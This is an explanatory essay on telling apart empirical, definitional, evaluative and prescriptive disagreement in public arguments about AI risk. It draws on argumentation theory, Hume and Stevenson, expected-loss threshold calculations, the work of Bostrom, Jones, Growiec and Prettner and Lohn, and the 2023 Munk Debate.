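# Separating empirical from evaluative disagreement in public arguments about AI risk

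## Kinds of claim in an argument about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm, whether to a loan applicant whom a biased program turns down or to everyone alive. People who argue about it in public disagree about what will happen, how good or bad it would be, and what anyone should do. A speaker can take a side on all three in a single remark. Suppose a senator says that "superintelligence is too dangerous to build", where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. To defend this remark, which sounds like a plain description, the senator would probably have to defend all the claims in this table.

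| Kind of claim | The senator's version | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical (present fact) | Nobody yet knows how to control a system that much abler than its makers | Observation |
| Empirical (cause) | Today's training methods give systems aims that their makers did not choose | Research into mechanisms |
| Empirical (forecast) | If a company builds superintelligence, catastrophe will probably follow | The later outcome |
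| Definitional | "Superintelligence" covers the systems that companies are trying to build | Agreement on the word |
| Evaluative | The danger outweighs the good that such a system would do | Moral argument |
| Prescriptive | Nobody should build it | Moral argument and bargaining |

At the end of 2026, the heads of AI companies argue about AI risk with one another, with their own researchers, and with academics, campaigners and legislators. They disagree about whether machines that surpass people would escape human control, and how soon such machines might arrive. They also disagree about harms that don't require superintelligence, such as discrimination or lost work, and about who should have the power to stop a company. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) described two camps: an "AI safety" group that worries about extinction and loss of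 control, and an "AI ethics" group that works on bias and other present harms. They also called the split arbitrary, since the members of each camp may be discussing quite different aspects of risk.

### What would settle each claim

An empirical claim is about present facts, future events, or what causes what. Claims about present facts are the easiest to settle, at least in principle, because someone can check them. For example, a tester can quickly find out whether a given model will explain how to pick a lock. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) even say in *Argument schemes* that nobody needs to argue for a claim that an immediate check can prove true.

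Forecasts can't be checked this way, because one has to wait for the outcome. The senator's forecast is harder still to check because it is both conditional and probabilistic. If governments heed the warning and nobody builds the AI, there will never be an outcome to compare with the forecast. And if a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance, neither a quiet decade nor a catastrophe would refute the forecast. Only a long run of forecasts by the same person shows whether events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

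Researchers can study causal claims now. They can train small systems in different ways and see which acquire unwanted aims, or look inside a model for the process that produces some behaviour. The weak point is the inference from existing systems to one that nobody has built.

A definitional claim is about what a word covers. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the example of a Scrabble player who defends a doubtful word by pointing out that it is in the dictionary. Whether that is a good argument depends on what the players agreed beforehand. If they chose the *Concise Oxford*, finding the word in Webster's doesn't help, and if they agreed to allow only words that everyone at the table knows, no dictionary helps. Similarly, one speaker may use "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats every expert at everything, and another may use it to mean a system that writes better software than people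 do. They can argue about whether it will arrive by 2028 without disagreeing about any fact. Agreeing on a definition ends that part of the dispute, and neither speaker need have been wrong. Agreement is harder to reach once a law contains the word, because the definition then determines which companies have to stop.

An evaluative claim is a claim about how good, bad or acceptable something is. No measurement can show whether a cure for most cancers would justify a 1% chance of catastrophe. People can still argue about it by drawing out what a view implies, or by comparing the case with one on which they already agree. Van Eemeren and Garssen hold that a justification may properly stop once it reaches a starting point that both parties accept. When people disagree about values, there may be no such point, or they may hold the same values and rank them differently. *Standpoints In Literary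 Reviews* (1998), a study of Dutch newspaper criticism, contains a small-scale example. A reviewer who admires a novel's style but finds nothing new in it may still condemn the book, if the reviewer thinks the purpose of a novel is to offer something new. Similarly, two people who both value medical progress and human control over the future can disagree about superintelligence because they rank those values differently.

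A prescriptive claim is a claim about what someone should do, such as ban, build or regulate something. People can resolve disagreements over these claims by bargaining as well as by moral argument, because they can agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. Sætra and Danaher suggest that those who fear extinction and those who care about present harms might join forces to pass regulation that deals with both. The two camps could do this without persuading each other of anything.

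### Standpoints in pragma-dialectics

Argumentation theory, the study of how people use reasons to convince one another, sorts claims in a similar way. In pragma-dialectics, an approach that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in the Netherlands in the 1970s, the purpose of argument is to resolve a difference of opinion over a standpoint, which is a position that someone takes on a claim and has to defend if asked. Pragma-dialecticians divide standpoints into descriptive, evaluative and prescriptive. *Standpoints In Literary Reviews* uses van Eemeren and Grootendorst's definitions: a descriptive proposition describes facts or events, an evaluative one expresses an assessment of them, and a prescriptive one (the older term is "inciting") calls for preventing or promoting some event or course of action. In *The Making of Argumentation Theory*, van Eemeren and van Haaften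 (2023) point out that a speaker advancing any of the three expects someone to doubt or reject the standpoint, since otherwise there would be no difference of opinion. They add that accepting a descriptive standpoint may amount to accepting that it is true.

These definitions do not include forecasts or causal claims by name, but both fit best among the descriptive standpoints. A forecast describes an event that has not happened yet, a causal claim describes a link between events, and either can be true or false regardless of how anyone feels about the events. "Empirical" is a better label for the whole group, if only because it is odd to call a guess about 2040 a description. The threefold division has no separate class for definitional claims. Pragma-dialecticians treat a definition mainly as a way to fix how the parties will use a word so that the discussion can continue.

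A sentence's grammar is a poor guide to the kind of claim it makes. "This book should be read world-wide" is phrased as advice, but readers of a review take it as praise. Most listeners would take the senator's remark as a call to stop, although it is phrased as a description.

Prescriptive standpoints usually rest on claims of the other kinds. Van Eemeren and Garssen give the name pragmatic argumentation to the commonest way of defending them: we should do something because it leads to a desirable result, or refrain because it leads to an undesirable one. Spelled out for the senator, the argument runs:

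- Standpoint: nobody should build superintelligence.
- Reason: building superintelligence leads to catastrophe.
- Unstated premise: nobody should do what leads to a result as undesirable as that.

They list six critical questions with which an opponent can test such an argument. When the questions are adapted to an argument for refraining, two of them call for evidence: whether building superintelligence leads to catastrophe, and whether people could avert the catastrophe more easily by other means, such as building more slowly. Two more call for a value judgement. One is whether the result is really undesirable, which is worth asking about a world where machines do nearly all the paid work, but not about extinction. The other is whether some other result would be worse, such as a hostile state getting there first. The question about side-effects calls for both evidence and a value judgement,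 because an answer has to cover which cures would come late if nobody built the system and how much the delay matters. The remaining question is whether people must always refrain from what leads to such a result, as the argument assumes without saying so.

Van Eemeren and Garssen would have the parties answer the causal question before the questions specific to pragmatic argumentation. That order is sensible for most disputes, but for superintelligence it could postpone the other questions indefinitely, since the causal question may stay open until somebody has built it.

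### "Is" and "ought", belief and attitude

The unstated premise matters because of a point David Hume made in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that moral writers shift from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without acknowledging or explaining the shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that nobody can correctly infer an "ought" from premises that contain only "is". R. M. Hare and other philosophers call this Hume's Law.

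The argument "AI will do most translators' work by 2030, so governments should slow it down" needs a premise about what governments owe to people whose trade disappears. Without that premise, the conclusion would not follow even if the forecast were certain. An opponent who thinks that governments owe these people retraining, or nothing, can accept the forecast. The argument "superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody should build it" also needs an evaluative premise, but almost everybody grants it, so hardly anyone notices that it is missing. Hume would have denied that reason alone establishes even this premise, because he held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

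Scholars still dispute what Hume meant. On one rival reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to form moral ideas in the first place, but once they have those ideas they may draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume himself often did. Hume's Law also assumes that purely factual statements contain no evaluation, and whether facts and values can be fully separated is itself disputed. A modest version of the law is enough for sorting arguments about AI. A speaker who goes from a forecast to a policy relies on an evaluative premise, and an opponent is entitled to hear it.

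Hume asked which conclusions follow from which premises. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, writing in the 1940s, asked what people disagree about, and separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views of the facts, and in attitude when one favours what the other opposes. Two engineers may both dread a machine that nobody can switch off, but disagree in belief because only one thinks the off switch will work. Two others may agree that within ten years AI will run most laboratories while people look on, but disagree in attitude because one looks forward to this and the other finds it humiliating.

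According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson wanted to clarify what moral problems are because he thought this might show how to resolve them, and in particular what scientific methods could contribute. He meant his analysis to cover a person who cannot decide as well as two people who disagree.

"The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", as summarised by Oxford University Press, holds that ethical arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that attitudes predominate in two respects. They determine which beliefs are relevant, so people arguing about AI look up how much water data centres use only if someone cares about it. They also determine when the argument ends, because it continues as long as the attitudes conflict. Scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and this may also change people's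 attitudes. The hopeful engineer who learns that the off switch fails will probably turn against the machine. The two people who differ about the laboratories already agree on the facts, so more facts of the same kind will not help them agree. How much of the public argument about AI resembles each case is an empirical question.

### The two parts of "risk"

The word "risk" makes empirical and evaluative questions harder to separate. Sætra and Danaher adopt the Institute of Risk Management's definition of risk as "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence". The probability is empirical, while the consequence is partly empirical (how many people lose what) and partly evaluative (how bad that is). So a speaker who calls the risk of extinction from AI "high" may mean that extinction is likely, or may think it unlikely but so terrible that even a small probability is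 worrying.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is a prescriptive claim, and the word "risk" appears in it without a probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign.

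Sætra and Danaher collect five complaints that critics made against this statement and similar warnings. Only one, that the risks are speculative and uncertain, is directly about probability. Another is that the warnings divert attention from real, present harms. This is a causal claim about attention, and it assumes an evaluative one, that the present harms deserve the attention more. A third complaint, that the warnings are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, is about the signatories' motives and could be true even if the danger is real. The remaining two, that such warnings keep people from exploiting AI's promise and that they feed hype, are about the effects of issuing a warning.

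Sætra and Danaher tried placing AI risks on a risk matrix, a chart that risk managers often use to plot likelihood against impact. They tentatively rated a runaway system that wipes out humanity as low likelihood and very high impact, bias and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and the environmental harm from data centres as high likelihood and medium or low impact. They offered these ratings only as an illustration and expected that proper analysis might change them. The "low" for extinction is a forecast that many people in the debate reject, and evidence could in principle change it. Rating the impact of extinction requires comparing wrongs that happen every day to identifiable people with the loss of everyone, and evidence alone cannot settle that comparison.

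A completed matrix would still not settle the prescriptive question of what to do. A company that recognises a risk can tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher observe that a company could acknowledge the extinction warning and decide to tolerate the risk for now. Whether that would be reasonable depends on the probability and severity of the harm, and on some rule for combining them.

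## How a forecast and a valuation combine into a policy

The simplest such rule compares expected losses. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p and would be a loss of size L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. Someone who does nothing expects to lose p × L. Someone who takes the precaution expects to lose only (1 − r) × p × L, but also pays C whatever happens. On average the precaution saves r × p × L, so it is worth taking if that is more than C, which is the same as saying:

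p > C / (r × L)

The quantity on the right is the threshold probability (p*), the probability of harm above which a person's own values favour acting. Each precaution has its own threshold, so a cheap safety test may be worth running at a probability of harm far too low to justify a worldwide ban.

Here p is a forecast and r is a causal claim about how well the precaution works. Halving r weakens the case for a precaution as much as halving p does, though r is easy to overlook. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI. In its model, the value of each month of pause depends on how fast safety knowledge grows that month, and a badly timed pause can raise the total risk.

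If the catastrophe is human extinction, everyone agrees on how many people die, so L is a matter of valuation. It depends on how bad those deaths are and whether the absence of later generations is a further loss. C is partly empirical and partly evaluative, because it includes side effects such as delayed cures.

Suppose Ada puts the risk at 20% and Ben at 0.12%, the median forecasts of the worried and sceptical sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Let r = 0.5, and let C = 2 and L = 100 in whatever unit they use to compare harms. The threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%, so Ada takes the precaution and Ben does not. If both count future generations and put L at 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.04% and both take the precaution, although Ada's forecast is still about 170 times Ben's.

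### Same or different forecasts, same or different values

Two people can agree or disagree in their forecasts and in their values, which gives four cases. In this table, C is still 2 and r is still 0.5.

| Case | Ada | Ben | Who takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast, same values | 20%, L = 100 | 20%, L = 100 | Both |
| Different forecasts, same values | 20%, L = 100 | 0.12%, L = 100 | Ada |
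| Different forecasts, same values | 20%, L = 10,000 | 0.12%, L = 10,000 | Both |
| Same forecast, different values | 0.12%, L = 100 | 0.12%, L = 10,000 | Ben |
| Different forecasts, different values | 20%, L = 10 | 0.12%, L = 10,000 | Ben |

In the last row, Ada thinks catastrophe far more likely than the other person does, yet she opposes the precaution because her L is only 10, which puts her threshold at 40%. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her policy, or the reverse, would get it wrong.

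Two forecasts lead to different policies only if the threshold for action lies between them. That is probably why one participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project saw no policy difference between a 1% and a 25% chance of catastrophe.

A small difference between two risk forecasts can reverse a policy. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a small chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth running for another year as long as the growth rate, divided by the yearly risk, exceeds the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the average American today. At a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10 and the AI should run, but at 2% the ratio is 5 and it should be shut down at once. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration, and no forecaster could plausibly distinguish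 between them.

### People who welcome AI successors

So far L has been a loss. Some people expect AI to displace humanity and think this would be good, or at least no worse than one human generation giving way to the next. For them L is negative, so the precaution's expected benefit, r × p × L, is also negative, and no probability can justify the precaution. Evidence that displacement is more likely than they thought strengthens their case against it.

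In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. His four premises are that nobody runs the world from a single agreed point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He treats the attitude people take to succession as a separate matter, and as a choice. They could be horrified, but he thinks "we should be proud" of bringing about so great a change. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

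Patel accepted all four steps but still wasn't comfortable. He pointed out that future humans might turn out to be Nazis, and that nobody would want to hand them power just because they were human. This is close to a pure case of two people sharing a forecast but holding different values. Sutton attributes the difference to how people feel about change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he has less to protect.

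The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar position with a different argument. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he writes that AIs might "eventually displace bio humans, either peacefully or via violent revolutions". But he argues that human descendants would also come to have strange values and push their elders aside, and asks why anyone should mind more when the descendants are artificial. He thinks people mind more because they over-generalise an instinct to side with their own faction, and he sees no strong reason to favour humans in this way.

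The sign of L depends on values, but also on what AI successors would be like, which is partly an empirical question. One reader replied to Hanson that many worried people expect AI successors to have no values at all, rather than different ones, like automated factories that go on building cars after the last human has died. Hanson might not welcome such successors either. Many successionists support succession only if the successors would be of the right kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that some of them explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, runs a series on what would make a successor "worthy".

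The sign of L does not explain all of their politics either. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* that Sutton, at a conference in 2025, counted calls for a pause, safety requirements and limits on computing power as centralised control driven by fear. He also rejects the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. So he disagrees with people who want a pause about both the forecast of catastrophe and the value of succession, and one would have to ask him which matters more to his policy.

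### The swap test

In the swap test, each side says what it would recommend if it held the other's probability. Suppose Ada and Ben both put L at 100. At Ben's 0.12% Ada would drop the precaution, and at Ada's 20% Ben would take it, so they disagree about the forecast and should spend their time on evidence. If neither would change their recommendation, more evidence about p would not settle the dispute. The test has to run in both directions because one side might change its recommendation when the other would not. If Ben puts L at 10, he will refuse the precaution even at Ada's 20%, while Ada would still give it up at his 0.12%.

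People can also imagine holding different values to see whether their policy would change. Hanson tried this and reported that even if he felt much more partial to humans, he would still think it far too early for strong regulation, because the arguments for "apocalypse soon" need too many unlikely things to coincide. His forecast alone is enough to lead him to his policy, so persuading him to side with humanity would change it very little.

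Two published papers allow a rough swap test. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today can expect to live longer if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon, even on "doomer" assumptions about the probability of disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what a benevolent planner would do for humanity as a whole, and conclude that heavy spending to reduce the risk of extinction is worthwhile even if the risk is low. Bostrom could adopt a pessimist's probability, and Growiec and Prettner an optimist's, without changing either main conclusion, so the difference between them must lie in the other terms.

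The test has a weakness because the reasons behind a person's probability can also affect their estimate of r. Someone who puts catastrophe at 90% because they think nobody can align such a system may also think that a six-month pause would achieve nothing, so their r is close to zero. An optimist who borrows the 90% but keeps an optimistic r has adopted a position that neither side holds. The test works better if people borrow their opponent's reasons along with the number.

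### The benefits that delay gives up

Bostrom disagrees with Growiec and Prettner partly about C, the loss caused by taking a precaution. A precaution that delays superintelligence also delays any good it would do, and Bostrom thinks this loss is enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding between a risky operation and a disease that will be fatal if untreated.

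His simplest model fits the threshold formula exactly. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it and the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The precaution is never to build superintelligence, so r = 1. Compared with success, each person loses all 1,400 years in a catastrophe and loses 1,360 years for certain under the precaution, so the threshold is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%.

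The 97% figure depends heavily on a forecast about medicine. If success brought only 20 extra years of life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. The figure depends just as heavily on an evaluative choice, since Bostrom counts only people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this is the correct stance, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view. If future generations also count, L is much larger and the 97% no longer applies.

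Never launching is also an extreme precaution. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best policy is usually to wait between a few months and a few years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and slow progress makes it nearly useless. The best date is also earlier for the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom adds that none of this implies a particular policy, and he lists ways a pause might backfire, such as by driving the work to less scrupulous developers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

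### Attitudes to risk

Growiec and Prettner's planner gains consumption from AI, where Bostrom's patients gain years of life, and extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer. Economists describe how quickly it loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and no amount of wealth can lift people over it. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would accept in return for 30% growth a year, discounting future welfare at 3% a year:

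| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The acceptable risk falls by a factor of about 40,000 over the paper's range of reasonable coefficients. The gap between Ada's forecast and Ben's looks modest by comparison. Jones finds the same sensitivity to the coefficient. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, a society with a coefficient of 1 should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

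The threshold formula still holds if people measure C and L in welfare rather than money. But two people who agree on every fact, and who both say they value prosperity and survival, can have thresholds thousands of times apart because of a parameter neither has thought about. Jones also finds one large exception to the caution of risk-averse societies. If AI lowers death rates, the gain and the loss are both measured in lives, and even risk-averse people may accept a large risk. This largely explains why Bostrom's threshold is so high. His disagreement with Growiec and Prettner is partly about what AI would deliver.

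### Consent

Adding up gains and losses leaves out who agreed to the gamble. Bostrom's heart patient chooses surgery for himself, but nobody has asked most of humanity whether to accept the risks of AI. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide for everyone, and think these people's careers suggest that they have exceptionally little fear of existential risk.

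A person who holds that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent can object to a 1% risk even if the formula puts the threshold at 97%. The objection doesn't depend on the size of L, and a better forecast won't answer it. Consent is also a problem for a ban, because the people who would die waiting for a cure have not agreed to wait. Even Sutton, who is enthusiastic about succession, told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

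### Ignorance too deep for one probability

The formula also needs a value for p, and there may not be a meaningful one. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence that a star will come up amounts to 1/6, because you know of one star. Lohn calls this Belief. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against a star, which gives 4/6, because you know of two blank sides. Based on the sides you have seen, 1/3 is a reasonable guess at the probability, but it doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

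Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show that experts disagree about something other than what their probabilities suggest. In Lohn's example, a sceptical group puts the probability at 0.1% and a concerned group puts it at 25%, yet both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would think they had strong evidence against catastrophe (49.95%), while the concerned group would think it had almost none (0.15%) and that nearly everything was unknown. The two groups would then agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the two groups these questions.

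The extra questions also affect how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If both regard the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both regard it as certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn concedes that the methods can give paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

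Lohn gives no rule for acting on the two numbers, and the threshold formula can't supply one. If the threshold for acting is 4%, the concerned group's Belief of 0.05% falls below it and its Plausibility of 99.85% is above it. A cautious person might go by Plausibility, but would then have to take precautions against almost any disaster that nobody has ruled out. Going by Belief means waiting for evidence that, in the case of extinction, might arrive too late. The choice depends on how a person feels about acting in ignorance, and people with identical evidence may differ on this value too.

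## Disagreement space and how a debate spreads

*Argumentation Theory* (Lewiński and Mohammed, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of the word "argument." An argument that someone makes is a set of premises and a conclusion, like the senator's case against superintelligence. An argument that people have is an exchange in which they dispute some claim, and its subject can change. Two people who begin with the probability of a catastrophe may be discussing regulation ten minutes later without having noticed the change.

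In 1992 the communication scholar Sally Jackson used the term "disagreement space" for the range of points a debate can move to. She defined it as the "entire complex of reconstructible commitments" (quoted in Schumann and Oswald, 2024, *Pragmatic perspectives on disagreement*), which means everything a listener can work out that the speaker must believe or intend, given what the speaker has said. An opponent can challenge any of these commitments.

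### Virtual standpoints

People commit themselves to more than they assert. Suppose a campaigner asks a scientist to sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in training large AI models. The campaigner has asserted nothing, but the request would make little sense unless the campaigner believed that a pause would reduce some danger, that companies might heed the letter, and that one more signature would help. It would also be insincere if the campaigner's real aim were to let a favourite company catch up.

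Each of these is a virtual standpoint, a position that the speaker has not taken but can be made to defend. It stays virtual until someone questions it. If the scientist answers "China won't pause", the campaigner has to argue that China would, or that it doesn't matter, and a claim that nobody had mentioned becomes the issue. If the scientist asks who is paying for the campaign, the issue becomes the campaigner's motives. The listener therefore has as much influence as the speaker over what the argument is about. The disagreement space has no obvious limit, because every reply is another speech act (something a person does by speaking, such as asking or promising) and brings its own commitments. Jackson developed the idea further with Frans van Eemeren, Rob Grootendorst and Scott Jacobs in *Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (1993), which brought it into pragma-dialectics.

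A challenge can also have an unclear target. In an example from Schumann and Oswald, Mark proposes Luigi's for their father's birthday because the food is homemade. Carrie can object that Luigi's underpays its staff, which leaves Mark little to dispute. Or she can ask, "Do you even know our father?" She might be objecting to Italian food, or to homemade food as a reason for choosing a restaurant. Mark has to guess which, and Carrie can deny whatever he guesses.

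"That's science fiction" can work in the same way in an argument about AI. It might mean that a dangerous machine is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that people fear it only because of films. When Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the phrase in an interview published by The Hub (2023), he explained that he meant a machine that leaps far beyond human intelligence as soon as somebody turns it on. An opponent can answer that, but would be in Mark's position without the explanation.

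### The four stages of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialecticians compare real arguments with an ideal model, the critical discussion, which has four stages:

1. Confrontation: the parties discover that they disagree, and about what.
2. Opening: they agree on who will defend which standpoint, and on what both sides already accept.
3. Argumentation: they give reasons and respond to criticism.
4. Conclusion: they establish whether anyone has to give up a standpoint or a doubt.

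Real discussions rarely go through the stages in order, and people often return to an earlier one. But if the confrontation stage doesn't establish what the disagreement is about, none of the later stages can work properly. Suppose Ada says that AI is an existential threat and Ben says that it isn't. Both could be right if Ada means that AI could one day kill everyone and Ben means that it won't do so in his lifetime.

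In the opening stage they need to decide who has to argue for what. If Ben merely doubts Ada's claim, only Ada has to give an argument, but if he holds the opposite, he has to give one too. They can't decide this while they have different claims in mind. In the argumentation stage, Ada explains how a more intelligent species might displace a less intelligent one, and Ben lists simple tasks at which chatbots fail. Both arguments may be good, but neither is an answer to the other. If Ben then says "all right, you've convinced me", neither of them knows which claim he has accepted.

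### More than two sides

Ada and Ben's dispute has only two parties. Lewiński and Aakhus (2014), in *Toward Polylogical Analysis Of Argumentation*, object that argumentation theorists usually analyse disputes as if they had two sides, although most public controversies have many. They call a many-sided controversy a polylogue, and describe it by its players, their positions and the places where they argue.

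Their example is the American dispute about carrying oil by rail. In December 2013 a train loaded with crude oil hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, causing a major fire. The people in the *New York Times* report on the dispute don't fit into two camps, although the newspaper presented it as one between oil producers and their critics. The owners of the tank cars thought the cars were already safe enough. The railway companies, who belong to the same industry, wanted the cars refitted or scrapped because accidents could hold back the oil trade. Federal safety officials, concerned for the public, had warned for over twenty years that the cars were unsuitable. Many residents wanted both the trains and oil production to slow down.

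So the railways and the safety officials wanted much the same thing for different reasons, while the residents questioned something both took for granted. Lewiński and Aakhus conclude that "disagreement is not limited to contradiction". Two positions can be incompatible even though neither simply denies the other.

People say different things in different places. Casselton's residents talked in a café, while railway executives met regulators behind closed doors and promised to look into slower trains and other routes. A player may prefer one place to another, or try to change its rules. Arguments about AI also spread across places. A researcher who signs an open letter, speaks on a stage and then replies to comments online may have to answer in each place for what they said in the others.

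A debate often also involves a third party who says nothing. In 1995 the oil company Shell published a newspaper advertisement defending its conduct in Nigeria. It was ostensibly a reply to campaigners, but Shell wanted to win over the general public and, on one reading that Lewiński and Aakhus discuss, to reassure its investors. Debaters on a stage similarly answer each other while hoping to persuade the audience.

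### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, put the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to an audience in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, argued for it. So did the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had recently helped lead a public call for a moratorium on AI research. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

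Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that 67% of the audience voted for the resolution before the debate, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% voted for it, a three-point swing that gave LeCun and Mitchell the win.

The organisers had opened a large disagreement space before anyone spoke. Their introduction on the same page contrasts "proponents of AI" with its detractors. It mentions deepfakes, propaganda, concentrated power and unregulated development, and only then the possibility of losing control of powerful AI. A person can be a proponent of AI and also accept the resolution, just as someone can love flying and think a particular aircraft is unsafe.

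The audience could vote for only one of two sides, but the debate was a polylogue, since even the two people on the same side did not necessarily agree with each other. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, and that he knew roughly how to make it safe. Mitchell thought that no AI capable of threatening humanity would arrive in the foreseeable future. If she was right, LeCun's safety plan was irrelevant for now, but her main reason for calm was mistaken if he was right.

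### Byrnes's five ways of talking past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, watched the debate and listed five ways the sides talked past each other. Most of the list applies to both sides, although Byrnes is firmly on Bengio and Tegmark's side, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within fifty years above 10%, and went on to discuss how one might change LeCun's and Mitchell's minds.

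One disagreement was over whether an estimate of the risk should count people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe. LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that somebody would make AI safe. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. Fire codes and fire engines usually keep a fire from spreading through a whole city, so an outside observer may reasonably conclude that spreading fires are not much of a problem. A fire chief should still treat them as one.

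LeCun's interview with The Hub fits this description. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem", comparable to making turbojets reliable, and said that if a safe version proved impossible, "we're just not going to build it". That last remark predicts what people will do rather than how machines will behave. Byrnes didn't think this difference caused much of the confusion, and later suggested that LeCun might see AI extinction much as most people see the possibility of everyone on Earth jumping off a cliff, which would end humanity but which nobody needs to campaign against.

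Byrnes was more bothered that the debate turned to timelines. The resolution doesn't mention a date or a type of AI, yet all four debaters and the moderator argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would lead to it. Byrnes points out that if astronomers discovered a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He complained most about Bengio, his own ally, for nearly conceding that the worry depends on AI arriving within twenty years. Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of catastrophe are easy to mix up. Bengio later corrected a summary of the debate that gave 10–50% as his probability of existential risk. The range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

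All five people on stage also switched between discussing how large the risk is and what governments should do about it, apparently without noticing. Byrnes thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thinks AI risk is a very big problem but mildly opposed a then-recent proposal to ban large training runs. Mistaking a forecast of disaster for a demand for a ban is one form of standpoint confusion.

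The fourth complaint is about priorities and mainly directed at Mitchell, who argued that even talking about existential risk was a dangerous distraction from misinformation, bias and other present harms. Byrnes replies that by this logic everything distracts from everything else. He adds that present and future harms overlap, since both are worse when nobody can inspect how a large model works. His main objection is that the argument assumes the resolution is false. If AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within fifty years, it would deserve attention even if other serious problems got less.

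Byrnes thinks both sides chose their arguments partly for the mood they created. For instance, a true statement about past technology panics can also make listeners feel that worriers are silly. He thinks choosing arguments this way works well for winning a debate but is a bad way to find out who is right.

Viewers on the other side noticed different faults. In a commentary for the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the arguments largely speculative and complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Anyone who agrees with them will probably think Mitchell's demands for evidence were the most relevant part of the debate. Whether a person considers an argument a digression depends partly on which questions they think are already settled.

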